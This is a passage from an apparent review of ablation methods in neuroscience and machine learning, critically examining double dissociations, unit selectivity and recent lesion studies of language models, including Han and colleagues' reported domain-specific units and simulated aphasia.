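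In 1995, Bullinaria and Chater reported that apparent double dissociations like these became single ones as they made networks larger. Bullinaria later suggested a way to check whether a network is large enough. For each unit, the researcher divides the input the unit gets from one earlier unit by its total input. A ratio above 1 means that losing that earlier unit would reverse the sign of the total. Many ratios exceeded 1 in a network with 30 middle units, but very few did in one with 100.

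Bullinaria estimates that a network may need tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of units before the problem disappears. Modern language models are enormous by comparison, but size alone doesn't guarantee that each unit contributes little. For example, Qin and colleagues found three critical neurons in one such model.

Large networks can still show the effect. In another network with 100 middle units, Bullinaria found that when irregular items were about 30 times as frequent as regular ones, slight damage mostly harmed the regular items and heavy damage mostly harmed the irregular ones. Removing units and removing connections had these effects at different rates, so some pairs of lesions crossed as Shallice required. The balance was delicate, but languages have a similar one because irregular words tend to survive only if people use them often.

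A separate question is whether the opposite deficits in small networks reflect anything the units have learned. In *Functional localization and double dissociations*, Medler, Dawson and Kingstone (2005) trained 20 networks on Bullinaria and Chater's task and zeroed each network's 16 middle units one at a time. On average, about five units per network caused more errors on the exceptions than on the regular items when zeroed, and about four did the opposite. The others had no effect or harmed both about equally.

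The researchers also examined what made each unit active. In one network, ten units each responded to a single input digit, and ablating them generally impaired performance on regular items. Three units responded to the exceptions, and ablating them impaired performance on those. Another three had no recognisable role, and ablating them had little effect. How sharply a unit's activity separated some inputs from others accounted for 78% of the variation in errors. The dissociations therefore reflected something the network had learned, although units in so small a network may be unusually specialised.

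The scores could still mislead. Another of these networks judged logical arguments. Ablating one unit made it fail on "if … then" arguments, and ablating another made it fail on "not both" arguments. But the first unit's activity showed that it responded to both kinds, so a researcher who had only the scores would have missed its response to "not both" arguments.

### Circuits whose workings are known

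An electronic circuit is a stricter test because engineers already know what its parts do. Chater and Ganis (1991), in *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes*, studied a flip-flop, a circuit of seven logic gates that stores one binary digit. The circuit could either copy each letter it received or hold one letter and ignore the rest. Of the lesions that caused a deficit, five stopped only copying, nine stopped only holding, and 16 stopped both.

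One half of the circuit lets the input through or blocks it, and the other half keeps the latest value and sends it out. Both tasks use both halves. The double dissociation therefore counts against the most accurate description of the circuit and favours the obvious but wrong one, that it has a copying module, a holding module and a switch between them. Chater and Ganis attribute this to the number of ways a gate can fail. A gate stuck at 0 affects the circuit differently from one that passes on a single input unchanged, even if both give the right output equally often. A double dissociation in a network may mislead in the same way if a researcher disables P by one method and Q by another.

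In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) used a simulation of the processor from an early Atari games console. They disabled each of its 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether the processor could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling some of the remaining 385 stopped only one game.

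If disabling one transistor stops only Donkey Kong from starting, and disabling another stops only Space Invaders, the two transistors form a perfect double dissociation. Jonas and Kording call the idea of a Donkey Kong transistor "grossly misleading", because transistors carry out simple steps in operations such as addition, and the result is unlikely to hold for other games. Donkey Kong really won't start without that transistor, but it is a mistake to treat the game as a single function when it combines many functions. Jonas and Kording suggest that lesioning would have been more informative if they could have made the processor repeat a single mathematical operation.

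### Choosing the most striking lesions

A researcher who examines enough lesions will eventually find two with opposite effects. Davies discusses a 2006 simulation by Plunkett and Bandelow, who trained a single network to form the plurals of 2,280 nouns and the past tenses of 946 verbs. They made 13,720 separate lesions, each removing a random 1% of the connections. They counted a type of word as spared if the network kept at least 95% of its original accuracy on that type, and as impaired if it kept no more than half. By this standard, 126 lesions impaired irregular verbs and spared regular ones, and one lesion did the reverse.

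Two of these lesions drawn at random would form this double dissociation about 1.3 times in a million, but a search through all 13,720 would certainly find it. Neuropsychologists fall somewhere between random sampling and exhaustive search, because they publish the patients who strike them as unusual. People who study networks are often closer to exhaustive search, since a program can ablate thousands of components overnight. This matters for the double dissociations that researchers reported in language models in 2026.

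Random error in the scores makes the problem worse. Suppose a researcher ablates 1,000 components, none of which affects animals and tools differently. Because the test has a limited number of questions, the difference between the two scores varies by chance with a standard deviation of 4 points. On average, the most extreme component in each direction will show a difference of about 13 points. If the researcher tests these two components again with new questions, the differences should shrink towards zero.

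Testing with new questions would not have removed Plunkett and Bandelow's rare case, because that lesion really did ruin regular verbs and spare irregular ones. Interpreting it requires knowing how rare it was. They also suggest comparing how often each pattern occurs. Damage to two separate systems should cause the two deficits about equally often, whereas their single network lost irregular verbs 126 times as often as regular ones. Comparing published patient cases in this way can't settle the matter, because they are not a representative sample.

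### Inference to the best explanation

Davies accepts that no rule of logic leads from a double dissociation to separate systems, but he denies that neuropsychologists need such a rule. Scientists in every field choose the explanation that accounts best for all the evidence, and evidence can favour an explanation without proving it. He expresses this with Bayes' theorem:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if there are two systems ÷ probability if there is one)

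He illustrates it with an imaginary brain with only two possible lesion sites. If there are two systems, they are equally likely to be spread across the whole brain or to occupy one site each. The table gives his invented probabilities that two patients will show a double dissociation.

| Patients' lesions | One system | Two systems, both spread out | Two systems in separate places |
|---|---|---|---|
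| In different places | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| In the same place | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 |

If nobody knows where the lesions are, the average probability for two systems is 0.0255, which is 25.5 times the probability for one system. If scans show that the lesions are in different places, the average rises to 0.0505, which is 50.5 times the one-system probability. Other evidence may still matter more. If the odds were 100 to 1 against two systems beforehand, a double dissociation 25.5 times as likely under two systems would still leave the odds about 4 to 1 against.

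The extra support from the location of the lesions depends on both patients having each system in the same place. If the systems were just as likely to have swapped places, knowing where the lesions were would add nothing. Networks give better evidence than patients in this respect, if the researcher ablates P and Q in the same network. Two separately trained networks could well have the same systems in different places.

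Research on reading shows how a double dissociation can change a debate without ending it. Of two patients, K.T. could read every regular word and made-up word but only 47% of irregular words, such as "pint", while W.B. could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest made-up ones. Many psychologists concluded that people have one route for looking up whole words and another for converting letters into sounds. Others built single networks that learned to read both regular and irregular words. Damaging these networks produced errors like K.T.'s, but Bullinaria reports that it did not produce errors like W.B.'s. Later versions added a second route through word meanings. The rival models now have two routes but still differ in what each route does. In the newer networks, the direct route from letters to sounds also helps with irregular words.

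Some networks also divide up their work. In 2022, Dobs and colleagues trained two networks of the same design, one to recognise faces and the other to recognise objects. *A tale of two lexica* reports that each did worse than the other on the task it had not learned. This suggests a practical reason for a brain or network to keep the two tasks apart, since features that are good for one are poor for the other.

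*Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* describes a single network that learned only to tell images apart, without category labels. Zeroing its face-selective units and zeroing its scene-selective units caused different recognition deficits. The selection problem is much less serious here because the researchers chose these units by what they responded to, not by searching for the most striking deficits.

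### Evidence that favours separate systems

To use Davies's reasoning, a researcher has to estimate how often a single system would produce the same double dissociation. The severity-matched random sets described earlier can provide this estimate if the researcher searches among them the same way they searched for P and Q. If the best pair of random sets usually crosses by 10 points and P and Q cross by 50, chance in choosing the sets is an unlikely explanation. For comparison, Davies suggests building a network with two separate routes, damaging it at random, and counting how often the double dissociation appears.

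The deficits should also extend beyond the original test, as E.W.'s did. If ablating P impairs naming animals but not answering questions about them, P may serve a step that matters only for naming, like the transistor that only Donkey Kong needs. Tasks that differ in a single operation make better tests than broad ones. If the model is small enough to retrain, the researcher can also check whether retrained versions develop components that dissociate, even if they are in different places.

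A double dissociation does not show how much the components the model uses for animals differ from those it uses for tools. To find out, the researcher can rank all the components by their importance for animals, rank them again for tools, and compare the two lists. Suppose 95 components are in the top 100 on both lists. P and Q could still form a perfect double dissociation if they were among the five on each list that are not shared, but it would be wrong to say that the model has one system for animals and another for tools. That description would be much more reasonable if only five components were in the top 100 on both lists.

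## Naming the function of the ablated component

Suppose a researcher has good evidence that ablating component P impairs a model's naming of animals and that tool naming depends on other components. The researcher still has to decide what to call P. Naming it after the failed test is the obvious choice but can mislead, because a component can matter for a test for reasons that have little to do with the test's subject.

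Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, disabled single units in networks that classify photographs. Ablating one of them significantly impaired recognition of ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles. The images that activated this unit most showed trade signs on a white background, and the three classes probably suffered because such objects often carry lettering or logos. A researcher who had tested only vehicles and animals would probably have called it a vehicle unit. The deficits of J.B.R. and of J.P., the patient of Siri and colleagues, likewise did not fit the obvious division between living and nonliving things.

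If an ablation impairs a model's answers about animals, at least three explanations are possible. The component may store knowledge of animals. It may store visual features, which matter more for knowing about animals than about tools. Or it may help distinguish similar things, which is harder with animals because they resemble one another more. These explanations roughly match the three main accounts of category-specific deficits in patients.

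### Causal relevance and causal role

Hu and colleagues distinguish causal relevance from causal role. A component is causally relevant to a behaviour if changing the component changes the behaviour. Its causal role is what it does to produce that behaviour. An ablation can establish relevance, but a drop in accuracy alone doesn't identify the role, because ablating components with different roles can produce the same drop.

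Saki Norouzi and colleagues concluded that certain neurons play a crucial role in encoding grammatical information, because disabling them often changed the part of speech of the model's next word. This is evidence that the neurons influence which part of speech comes next. But disabling a neuron that only promotes words ending in "-ly" would have a similar effect on adverbs, even if the neuron didn't represent adverbs as a grammatical category.

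To identify a component's role, Hu and colleagues recommend stating what operation it is supposed to perform, then predicting where and when the effect will appear, which later quantities will change, and which will stay about the same. If a unit carries grammatical number, setting it to its value for "the key" while the model reads "the keys" should change "are" to "is" and "have" to "has", but not which verb the model chooses. A unit that only promotes the word "are" would fail the test with "have".

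A model's design can also supply predictions. In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) reasoned that models that name pictures choose words by meaning but have no stage that encodes a word's sounds, so damaged models should match patients' errors of meaning but not their errors of sound. Yang and colleagues had already found that damaged models seldom replace a word with one that sounds like it, an error that dominates some patients' naming, so the prediction was not entirely new. But it follows from what the model can do, and a match on errors of sound would have counted against the prediction.

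The component may also be the wrong thing to name. Hu and colleagues cite recordings from the prefrontal cortex in which researchers could still read task information from the activity of many neurons after excluding the individually selective ones. If a model's knowledge of animals is similarly spread across many units, no single unit should be named for it.

### Selectivity as a guide to function

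Researchers often name a unit after whatever activates it most. A unit is *selective* for a category if it responds strongly to that category and weakly to others. It is natural to assume that the network needs such units to recognise their categories, and Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether selective units matter more than others. They measured selectivity as

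selectivity = (*m*₁ − *m*₂) / (*m*₁ + *m*₂)

Here *m*₁ is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and *m*₂ is its average for all the other classes. A unit that averages 6 for dogs and 2 for everything else scores 0.5.

Morcos and colleagues zeroed units one at a time in three image networks. In a network that classified handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the harm from ablating it was only 0.095. In one that classified small photographs, it was −0.428, so ablating more selective units tended to do less harm. Early layers accounted for most of this negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. In the third and largest network, ablating highly selective units did no more harm than ablating others.

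Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020) obtained a similar result in *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*. Deleting a selective unit slightly improved performance, while deleting unselective ones made it significantly worse. But the networks did best with both kinds, so the selective units were not useless.

Zhou and colleagues replied to Morcos and colleagues by measuring the loss of accuracy on each class separately. Their network sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place. Ablating a unit that responded to beds lowered the network's overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered its accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. A loss of 23 points on one class out of 365 lowers the average by only about 0.06 points, so it would be hard to detect from overall accuracy.

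More than half of the units in the same layer, when ablated, lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. With so many classes, chance would inflate the worst drop. But ablating random directions in activation space caused smaller worst drops than ablating units did, so chance can't explain the whole effect. More selective units also tended to cause larger drops on their most affected class. The two studies are therefore compatible, since a selective unit can matter a great deal for a few classes and very little on average.

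Ablation alone doesn't tell us what a unit does. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) combined ablation with a separate way of naming units. They used another model to mark where objects such as trees and airplanes appeared in each image, and gave each unit the label that best matched the places where it was most active.

The four units whose loss most impaired recognition of ski resorts were labelled snow, mountains, houses and trees. Zeroing all four lowered accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%, where guessing gives 50%. Zeroing the 20 most important units lowered it to 53.5%, while accuracy across all 365 classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. The labels suggest that the network recognised ski resorts from things they contain, some of which it could also use to recognise other scenes. Without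 the labels, these results might have suggested a set of ski-resort units.

The labels are approximate. The area where the airplane unit was active and the area that showed an airplane overlapped in just 9% of their combined area. But when Bau and colleagues tested this label on new images, the unit's activation alone distinguished airplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy.

Their results also help explain why a unit's selectivity for a class predicts its importance so poorly. Snow appears in several kinds of scene, so a unit that detects it may have a clear function without being selective for any one of them. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that they had measured selectivity for classes, not for features such as snow.

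*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) argues that ablating single units can test only whether a trained network uses its selective units, not whether it had to develop them, and that redundancy may make even this test misleading. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes how Leavitt and Morcos tested whether networks need class selectivity by penalising it during training. Networks did not need to learn class selectivity, and learning it impaired some of them. So even if ablating a face unit impairs a network's recognition of faces, another network might recognise them equally well without any such unit.

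*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) searched language models for neurons selective for each of 200 entities. The study identified the neurons using template prompts, then ablated them and tested the models on a separate set of questions. Ablation impaired the models' recall of facts about the particular entity. Because the two steps used different text, the neurons are less likely to be specific to the templates' wording. But ablating a neuron could cause this loss whether the neuron stores facts about the entity or recognises its name. The neurons were mostly in early layers, which fits name recognition somewhat better, but their location can't settle which function they have.

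### Language units that track script

Researchers have also found units in multilingual models that are active mainly for one language, and these could be called Hindi units or Russian units. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, tested whether such units respond to the language itself or to its script. They studied Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters and Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion.

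They chose units by entropy, as Namazifard and Galke did, keeping the 1% whose activity was most concentrated in particular languages. They then rewrote the same sentences in Latin letters, keeping the words and their order, and searched for language units again. In a separate test, they kept the script but shuffled the words within each sentence. If the units responded to the language itself, changing the script should have made little difference.

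The overlap between two sets of units is the number in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If each set has 100 units and they share 40, the overlap is 40/160, or 0.25. In the larger Llama model, the sets for original and Latin script overlapped by about 0.25, and those for original and shuffled text by about 0.60. In the smaller Llama model, the overlap between scripts was only about 0.11. The units for text rewritten in Latin letters also hardly overlapped with those for English, so the model was not simply treating this text as English.

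One possible objection is that the models could not understand the rewritten text. Verma and colleagues had the models translate it into English and scored how closely each translation matched a reference translation in meaning. The larger Llama model scored 0.67 for Russian in Latin letters and 0.75 for ordinary Russian, so poor understanding is an unlikely explanation for the Russian results. It is a more plausible explanation for Hindi (0.42 in Latin letters and 0.72 in ordinary script) and especially for Korean (0.14 and 0.68).

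"Script" may also be an imprecise name. Rewriting Hindi in Latin letters changes the tokens as well as the script, while shuffling the words preserves most of the tokens, so units that respond to particular tokens could produce the same results. Verma and colleagues reply that the overlap stayed low in the middle layers, far from the input, but a difference that began with the tokens may carry over to those layers. A researcher could test this by dividing Hindi words into unusual tokens without changing the script. If the same units remained active, there would be better evidence that they track script.

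The ablation results are harder to interpret. Verma and colleagues replaced the activations of Hindi units with their average activations on English text and measured perplexity on 100 Hindi sentences. The table gives perplexity after ablation divided by perplexity before it, so a value above 1 means that ablation raised perplexity.

| Hindi units ablated | Llama, 1 billion | Llama, 8 billion | Gemma, 2 billion |
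|---|---|---|---|
| Found with both scripts | 1.05 | 1.06 | 2.23 |
| Found only with the original script | 0.31 | 7.74 | 0.68 |

Ablating random units in the Llama models gave values between 0.95 and 0.99. The units found only with the original script clearly mattered in those models, but ablating them lowered perplexity in one and raised it in the other. Verma and colleagues attribute both changes to the models switching languages. They found that the smaller model often continued Hindi sentences in fluent English. Because this explanation covers both a fall and a rise, it needs separate evidence, such as a count of each model's continuations in each language.

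The paper's conclusions from these results also conflict. According to the main text, units found with both scripts are more necessary for generating text. According to the appendix, those units are not causally important, and units tied to script matter most. The Llama results fit the appendix better, but in Gemma, ablating the units found with both scripts more than doubled perplexity. These results show that both sets can be relevant, but they don't establish what role either plays.

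The errors in a damaged model's text indicate the ablated component's function better than perplexity does. When Verma and colleagues zeroed the units they had found with both normal and shuffled text, the smaller Llama model's perplexity on Hindi rose by a factor of 2.79, compared with 1.06 for random units. The model also began mixing Hindi and Latin letters within single words, which did not happen after random ablation. This suggests that the units help keep the script consistent within a word. Perplexity alone could not have distinguished that role from knowledge of Hindi grammar.

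The same question arises for the language-specific ablations of Cui and colleagues. Ablating weights important for English or French worsened predictions of brain activity more for English and French speakers than for Chinese speakers. This could reflect similarities between the two languages, but English and French also share an alphabet and many spellings. The listeners heard the story, while the models processed it as text, so the alphabet could have affected the models. Repeating the analysis with Chinese in Latin letters would help separate these explanations.

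### A hypothetical test of animal units

In a hypothetical language model, ablating 200 units lowers accuracy by 30 points on questions about animals and by 5 points on questions about tools. The questions are well matched, and random ablations matched for severity do not produce a similar gap. The table shows what each explanation predicts for further tests. "Visual features" here means knowledge of how things look, which a language model can learn from text.

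| Test | The units store animal knowledge | The units store visual features | The units separate similar things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemstones | Little loss | Large loss | Large loss when the model must tell similar stones apart |
| What animals do | Large loss, as with their appearance | Smaller loss than for their appearance | Large loss only when the answer distinguishes similar animals |
| Dog from wolf, and dog from hammer | Loss on both, but less with the hammer if the model can rule it out | Loss when the choice depends on appearance, mostly with the wolf | Large loss with the wolf, little with the hammer |
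| Heavier damage to units of the same kind | Animals approach chance, while tools lose little more | Animals fall further, and tools begin to lose knowledge of appearance | Similar things in every category become confused, and broad distinctions fail last |

A large loss on gemstones would be strong evidence against the ablated component storing animal knowledge, but it would not distinguish between the other two explanations unless the researcher varied how similar the stones were. The comparison between the wolf and the hammer is weak by itself, because a model that has forgotten what dogs are like may still know that a hammer doesn't bark, so it could choose correctly by elimination.

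Fine distinctions may also fail first under many kinds of damage. *Revisiting the Role of Relearning in Semantic Dementia* (2025) notes that patients with this disease confuse similar things before they confuse members of different categories. A simple linear network reproduced the same order when it relearned after damage, although it had no separate part for fine distinctions. The researcher should therefore check whether targeted ablation impairs fine distinctions more than equally severe random ablation.

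A better test would vary category, appearance and similarity independently. It would need many questions of each kind illustrated by these four.

| Example question | Animal knowledge | Visual features | Separating similar things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a robin have feathers or fur? | Loss | Loss | Little loss |
| Which hibernates, a hedgehog or a porcupine? | Loss | Little loss | Loss |
| Is a pearl shiny or dull? | Little loss | Loss | Little loss |
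| Which cuts metal, a hacksaw or a tenon saw? | Little loss | Little loss | Loss |

Each explanation predicts a different pattern. If ablation lowered accuracy by 25 points on the questions about robins and pearls and by 3 on the others, the units would probably store visual features. If the large drop was on the questions about hedgehogs and hacksaws instead, the units would probably help to distinguish similar things. The second result would also mean that the original test had missed a deficit with tools because it contained too few tools that resemble each other.

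If accuracy fell by 15 points on all four kinds of question, none of the three names would fit well. The 200 units might do something more general, or some might store visual features while others separate similar things. The researcher could look for a mixture by ablating the units in smaller groups and repeating the four tests, though redundancy might hide the effect of ablating a small group.

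Probes could also test the proposed roles. If the units store visual features, new probes trained on later layers after the ablation should be less accurate at predicting the colour and shape of both animals and gemstones, but about as accurate as before at predicting where animals live. If the units separate similar things, the probes should still distinguish animals from tools but be less accurate at distinguishing dogs from wolves.

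### Direct tests of living and nonliving things

Most direct tests of how damage affects knowledge of living and nonliving things have used small networks built for the purpose, such as those of Farah and McClelland and of Guest and colleagues. The researchers chose the features of every item, so they could trace a deficit to the features responsible for it. No published ablation study of a large language model appears to have compared the two categories directly. Yang and colleagues grouped their damaged model's naming mistakes by type of error rather than by whether the pictures showed living things.

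The nearest test in a larger trained network is in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle zeroed four groups of units, selective for faces, scenes, bodies and written words, and measured the effect of each ablation on 1,000 categories of photograph, many of them animals or man-made objects. They identified each group with the same images that neuroscientists use to find category-selective areas in the brain. The intact network's top five predictions included the right category 61.5% of the time.

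The effects of the four ablations were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.02 across the 1,000 categories. Ablating face units impaired recognition of dog breeds and seat belts, ablating body units impaired recognition of animals and clothing, and ablating word units impaired recognition of insects and padlocks. The deficits therefore did not follow the division between living and nonliving things.

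A researcher who tested only animals and tools might have named the face units after dogs. The seat belts make that name implausible. Pictures of seat belts often include the person wearing one, so the units may respond to faces in the photographs. Padlocks and insects have no such obvious connection with written words, so the units that responded to words may detect a simpler visual feature that all three share.

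The name "face unit" can also mislead if it implies that the unit works like a face-selective area in the brain. Dipani and Ratan Murty used a standard brain-scanning test to identify category-selective units in 35 networks and found that the networks' category selectivity differed systematically from that of human visual cortex (*Category-selectivity in ANNs differs systematically from human fMRI responses*).

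## Recent ablation studies of language models checked step by step

In August 2026, Han and colleagues concluded from ablation that large language models divide mental work in much the same way as the human brain. They reported largely separate units for language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. The study's broad conclusion and many controls make it a good one to check step by step. Other researchers have damaged language models to make them write like people with aphasia. Some of them chose the symptom first and then searched for a lesion that would produce it, which adds another source of error.

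### How Han and colleagues chose the units

Each of the four domains corresponds to a known network in the human brain. The 46 tasks consist of *minimal pairs*, two versions of a problem that differ slightly but have different answers.

| Domain | Tasks | Example of a minimal pair |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | "The actresses" needs "stand", but "the actress" needs "stands" |
| Formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code) | 20 | 132 − 129 and 130 − 129 |
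| Physical reasoning | 9 | A rubber duck floats in the bath, but an iron chain sinks in a pool |
| Social reasoning | 9 | Ali feels joyful after winning a competition, but sad after losing it |

The researchers tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each model, they kept only the pairs in which it answered both versions correctly, and they dropped any task where it did so on fewer than 60% of pairs (guessing would give 25%).

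These models have between 1.3 and 2.5 million units in their MLP blocks, so testing each unit separately with counterfactual ablation would take over a million runs for each pair. *Attribution patching* estimates the effect of every unit from one run on each version and one calculation of gradients:

score = (activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the logit difference between the two answers changes with the unit's activation. Suppose a unit's activation is 7 for "the keys" and 3 for "the key", and each increase of 1 in activation raises the logit difference between "are" and "is" by 0.1. The score is (7 − 3) × 0.1, or 0.4, so replacing 7 with 3 should lower the logit difference by about 0.4. A unit scores zero if it responds to plurals but has no influence on the verb, or if it influences the verb but responds equally to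 both versions.

The estimate assumes that the gradient stays the same from 7 to 3, which may be wrong for a large change. Han and colleagues also calculated the scores only at the last position before the answer, so they could miss units that matter only while the model reads earlier words.

For each task, they selected the 0.1% of units with the highest scores (1,311 to 2,523 units, depending on the model). They then applied counterfactual ablation to these units while the model attempted each of the other 45 tasks. They left out the task used to choose the units because an effect there was almost certain.

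Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points on other tasks in the same domain and 2.5 points on tasks in other domains. The table gives the average losses in points for each domain.

| Domain | Loss on its own tasks | Loss on other domains' tasks | Ratio of the first two losses | Loss on its tasks after ablating other domains' units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 44.3 | 0.4 |
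| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 10.6 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 3.7 |

Formal reasoning supplies 380 of the 580 within-domain combinations because it has so many tasks, and this raises the overall average. Weighting the four domains equally gives average losses of 19.1 points within domains and 2.4 across them, which is still a large difference. The ratio for language, 44.3, is high partly because the loss on other domains was less than half a point. For social reasoning, neither comparison between domains was statistically significant (p = 0.074 and 0.146), so the evidence for separate units is weaker than for the other domains.

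### Items and baselines

Minimal pairs match length and format within each pair, but arithmetic questions still differ from questions about feelings. Tasks in the same domain share vocabulary, and some share a layout. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, with two worked examples before the question. Three of the social tasks also begin with two worked examples. If layout explains part of the result, ablating the units for the seven physical tasks should impair these three social tasks more than the other six, a difference that domain averages would hide.

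To address the problem of shared vocabulary, Han and colleagues measured the similarity of the tasks' prompts in four ways, grouped the tasks by each measure, and compared the groups with the four domains. On their scale, 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the match expected by chance. Grouping the tasks by shared units scored 0.78, while grouping them by prompt similarity scored 0.39 for the meaning of whole sentences, 0.36 for the meanings of individual words, 0.12 for word counts, and 0.04 for one model's input representations.

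They also used a regression to predict how many units two tasks share from whether the tasks belong to the same domain and how similar their prompts are. Domain remained a significant predictor whichever measure of similarity they used. Its coefficient was 0.14 when they controlled for sentence meaning, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 with the other three measures. Similar meaning may therefore account for many of the shared units, but apparently not all.

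These controls compare the prompts but not the answers. All the arithmetic tasks and many of the code tasks end in a number, while most of the language tasks end in a singular or plural word. Because the researchers chose units by their effect just before the answer, some "formal reasoning" units may simply make the model more likely to output a number. The logic tasks offer a partial check, since their answers are statements or "yes" and "no". A more direct check would be to give the arithmetic problems yes-or-no answers.

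GPT-2, with only 124 million parameters, served as another control. It got both versions right on 77% of language pairs but on only 3% to 9% in the three reasoning domains, usually because it chose the same answer for both versions. Tasks in the same domain shared 2.67 times as many units as tasks in different domains, versus an average of 4.4 times in the large models. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.57. If the wording of the tasks were enough to produce the four groups, they should have been clearer in GPT-2.

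The comparison with GPT-2 is useful, but it changes more than the ability to solve the tasks. The top 0.1% of GPT-2's units is only about 37 units, which makes estimates of overlap noisy. GPT-2 may also represent the wording less fully. A large model from early in its training would be a closer comparison. Han and colleagues also measured only overlap in GPT-2 and did not repeat the ablations.

General damage is unlikely to explain the main result, because each ablation disabled the same number of units that mattered for some task. This is a stricter comparison than ablating random units. Unequal difficulty is also an unlikely explanation, because the intact models did about equally well in the four domains (81% to 85%) and performance in each domain fell more when its own units were ablated than when the other domains' units were.

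### Three ablation methods and compensation

Han and colleagues compared counterfactual ablation with mean and zero ablation in one model, Qwen2.5-32B. The table gives the average loss in points on other tasks in the same domain.

| Domain | Counterfactual | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
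| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

All three ablation methods harmed other tasks in the same domain more than tasks in other domains, but the size of the effect depended on the method. Han and colleagues acknowledge that counterfactual ablation actively misleads the model. The average loss of 25.9 points therefore shows how strongly these units can push a model towards the wrong answer, and it overstates how much the model relies on them.

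After mean ablation, the model lost only 1.8 points on other physical reasoning tasks. Other units may carry the same information, or later layers may have made up for the loss. The researchers can't distinguish these explanations because they neither froze later components nor looked for backups. They could recalculate the attribution scores after the ablation and then ablate any units whose scores had risen sharply.

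### What the double dissociations support

The ablations doubly dissociate language, physical reasoning and formal reasoning from one another, and differences in severity can't explain the losses. Whether these are separate systems depends partly on how many units the tasks share. Two tasks shared about 6% of their top units if they were in different domains and about 23% if they were in the same domain, so even similar tasks have mostly different top units.

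When Han and colleagues selected the top 5% of units instead of the top 0.1%, these shares rose to about 25% and 19%. Random sets of that size would share 5% of their units. The domains are clearly separate only among the most influential units, and many moderately important units matter for several domains. Ablating the top 5% in Qwen2.5-32B lowered scores by 43.0 points within domains and 16.6 across them, so the effect was still selective, but much less than with the top 0.1%.

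The matching errors in the models' writing are weaker evidence than the scores. They come from one model's answers to a single question about a rubber band left in a hot car. To make the errors visible, the researchers zeroed the top 5% of units for each domain, far more than in the main experiment.

The domain names may also be too broad for the units. Five of the eight language tasks depend on whether a word is singular or plural, and only one tests knowledge of word meanings, so the "language units" may mainly handle grammatical number. A researcher could check this by ablating them and testing the model on word order or on understanding a story. The comparison with the brain is also partly an assumption, because Han and colleagues assigned tasks to domains by what each brain network is thought to do, and many of the tasks have not been tested in brain scans.

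These checks support a narrower conclusion, that in all six models the units that most influence the answer to one task tend to influence similar tasks much more than dissimilar ones. This pattern is clearest for language and formal reasoning and least certain for social reasoning. Part of it could arise because similar tasks share kinds of answer, layouts or narrow operations such as choosing a plural. If so, the units would still be specialised, but for something narrower than the names of the four domains suggest.

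### Attempts to produce types of aphasia

People with *Broca's aphasia* speak in short, effortful phrases and often leave out small grammatical words, but understand others fairly well. People with *Wernicke's aphasia* speak fluently but say little that makes sense, and have trouble understanding others. If damage to different parts of a language model produced similar patterns of impairment, it would suggest that the model separates grammar from meaning.

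Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Brains and Models*, looked for such parts in a *mixture-of-experts* model. Each of its 16 layers has 64 small blocks called experts, and the model sends each token to only eight of them. They disabled one expert at a time by giving it random weights, then tested the model on grammar and on judging how similar two sentences are in meaning. Disabling an expert lowered the grammar score in 1,020 of 1,024 cases, usually only slightly, so a drop in the score is weak evidence of what an expert does.

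The researchers disabled groups of experts that mattered most for grammar to imitate Broca's aphasia, and groups that mattered most for meaning to imitate Wernicke's. They excluded four experts that ranked in the top 15 for both, to keep the impairments specific. This is reasonable for simulating two distinct disorders, but it removes evidence that the model relies on some of the same experts for both abilities.

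Disabling the top 10% of the grammar experts lowered grammar accuracy from 75.4% to 57.4% (guessing gives 50%). Disabling the top 10% of the meaning experts lowered the correlation with human similarity ratings from 0.57 to 0.11. These scores show only that each lesion lowered performance on the test the researchers had used to choose it, which isn't enough to establish a double dissociation.

The comparison with patients uses answers to a question about making a sandwich. The model with damaged grammar experts wrote "classic" five times in a row. A patient with Broca's aphasia also repeated words, but language models often get stuck in loops whatever the damage.

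The researchers then retrained the undamaged experts on everyday dialogue, which raised grammar accuracy from 57.4% to 65.4%. Training on examples from the grammar test raised it to 98.9%, above the intact model's 75.4%. The model had evidently learned the test, so this result is poor evidence that it recovered a lost ability.

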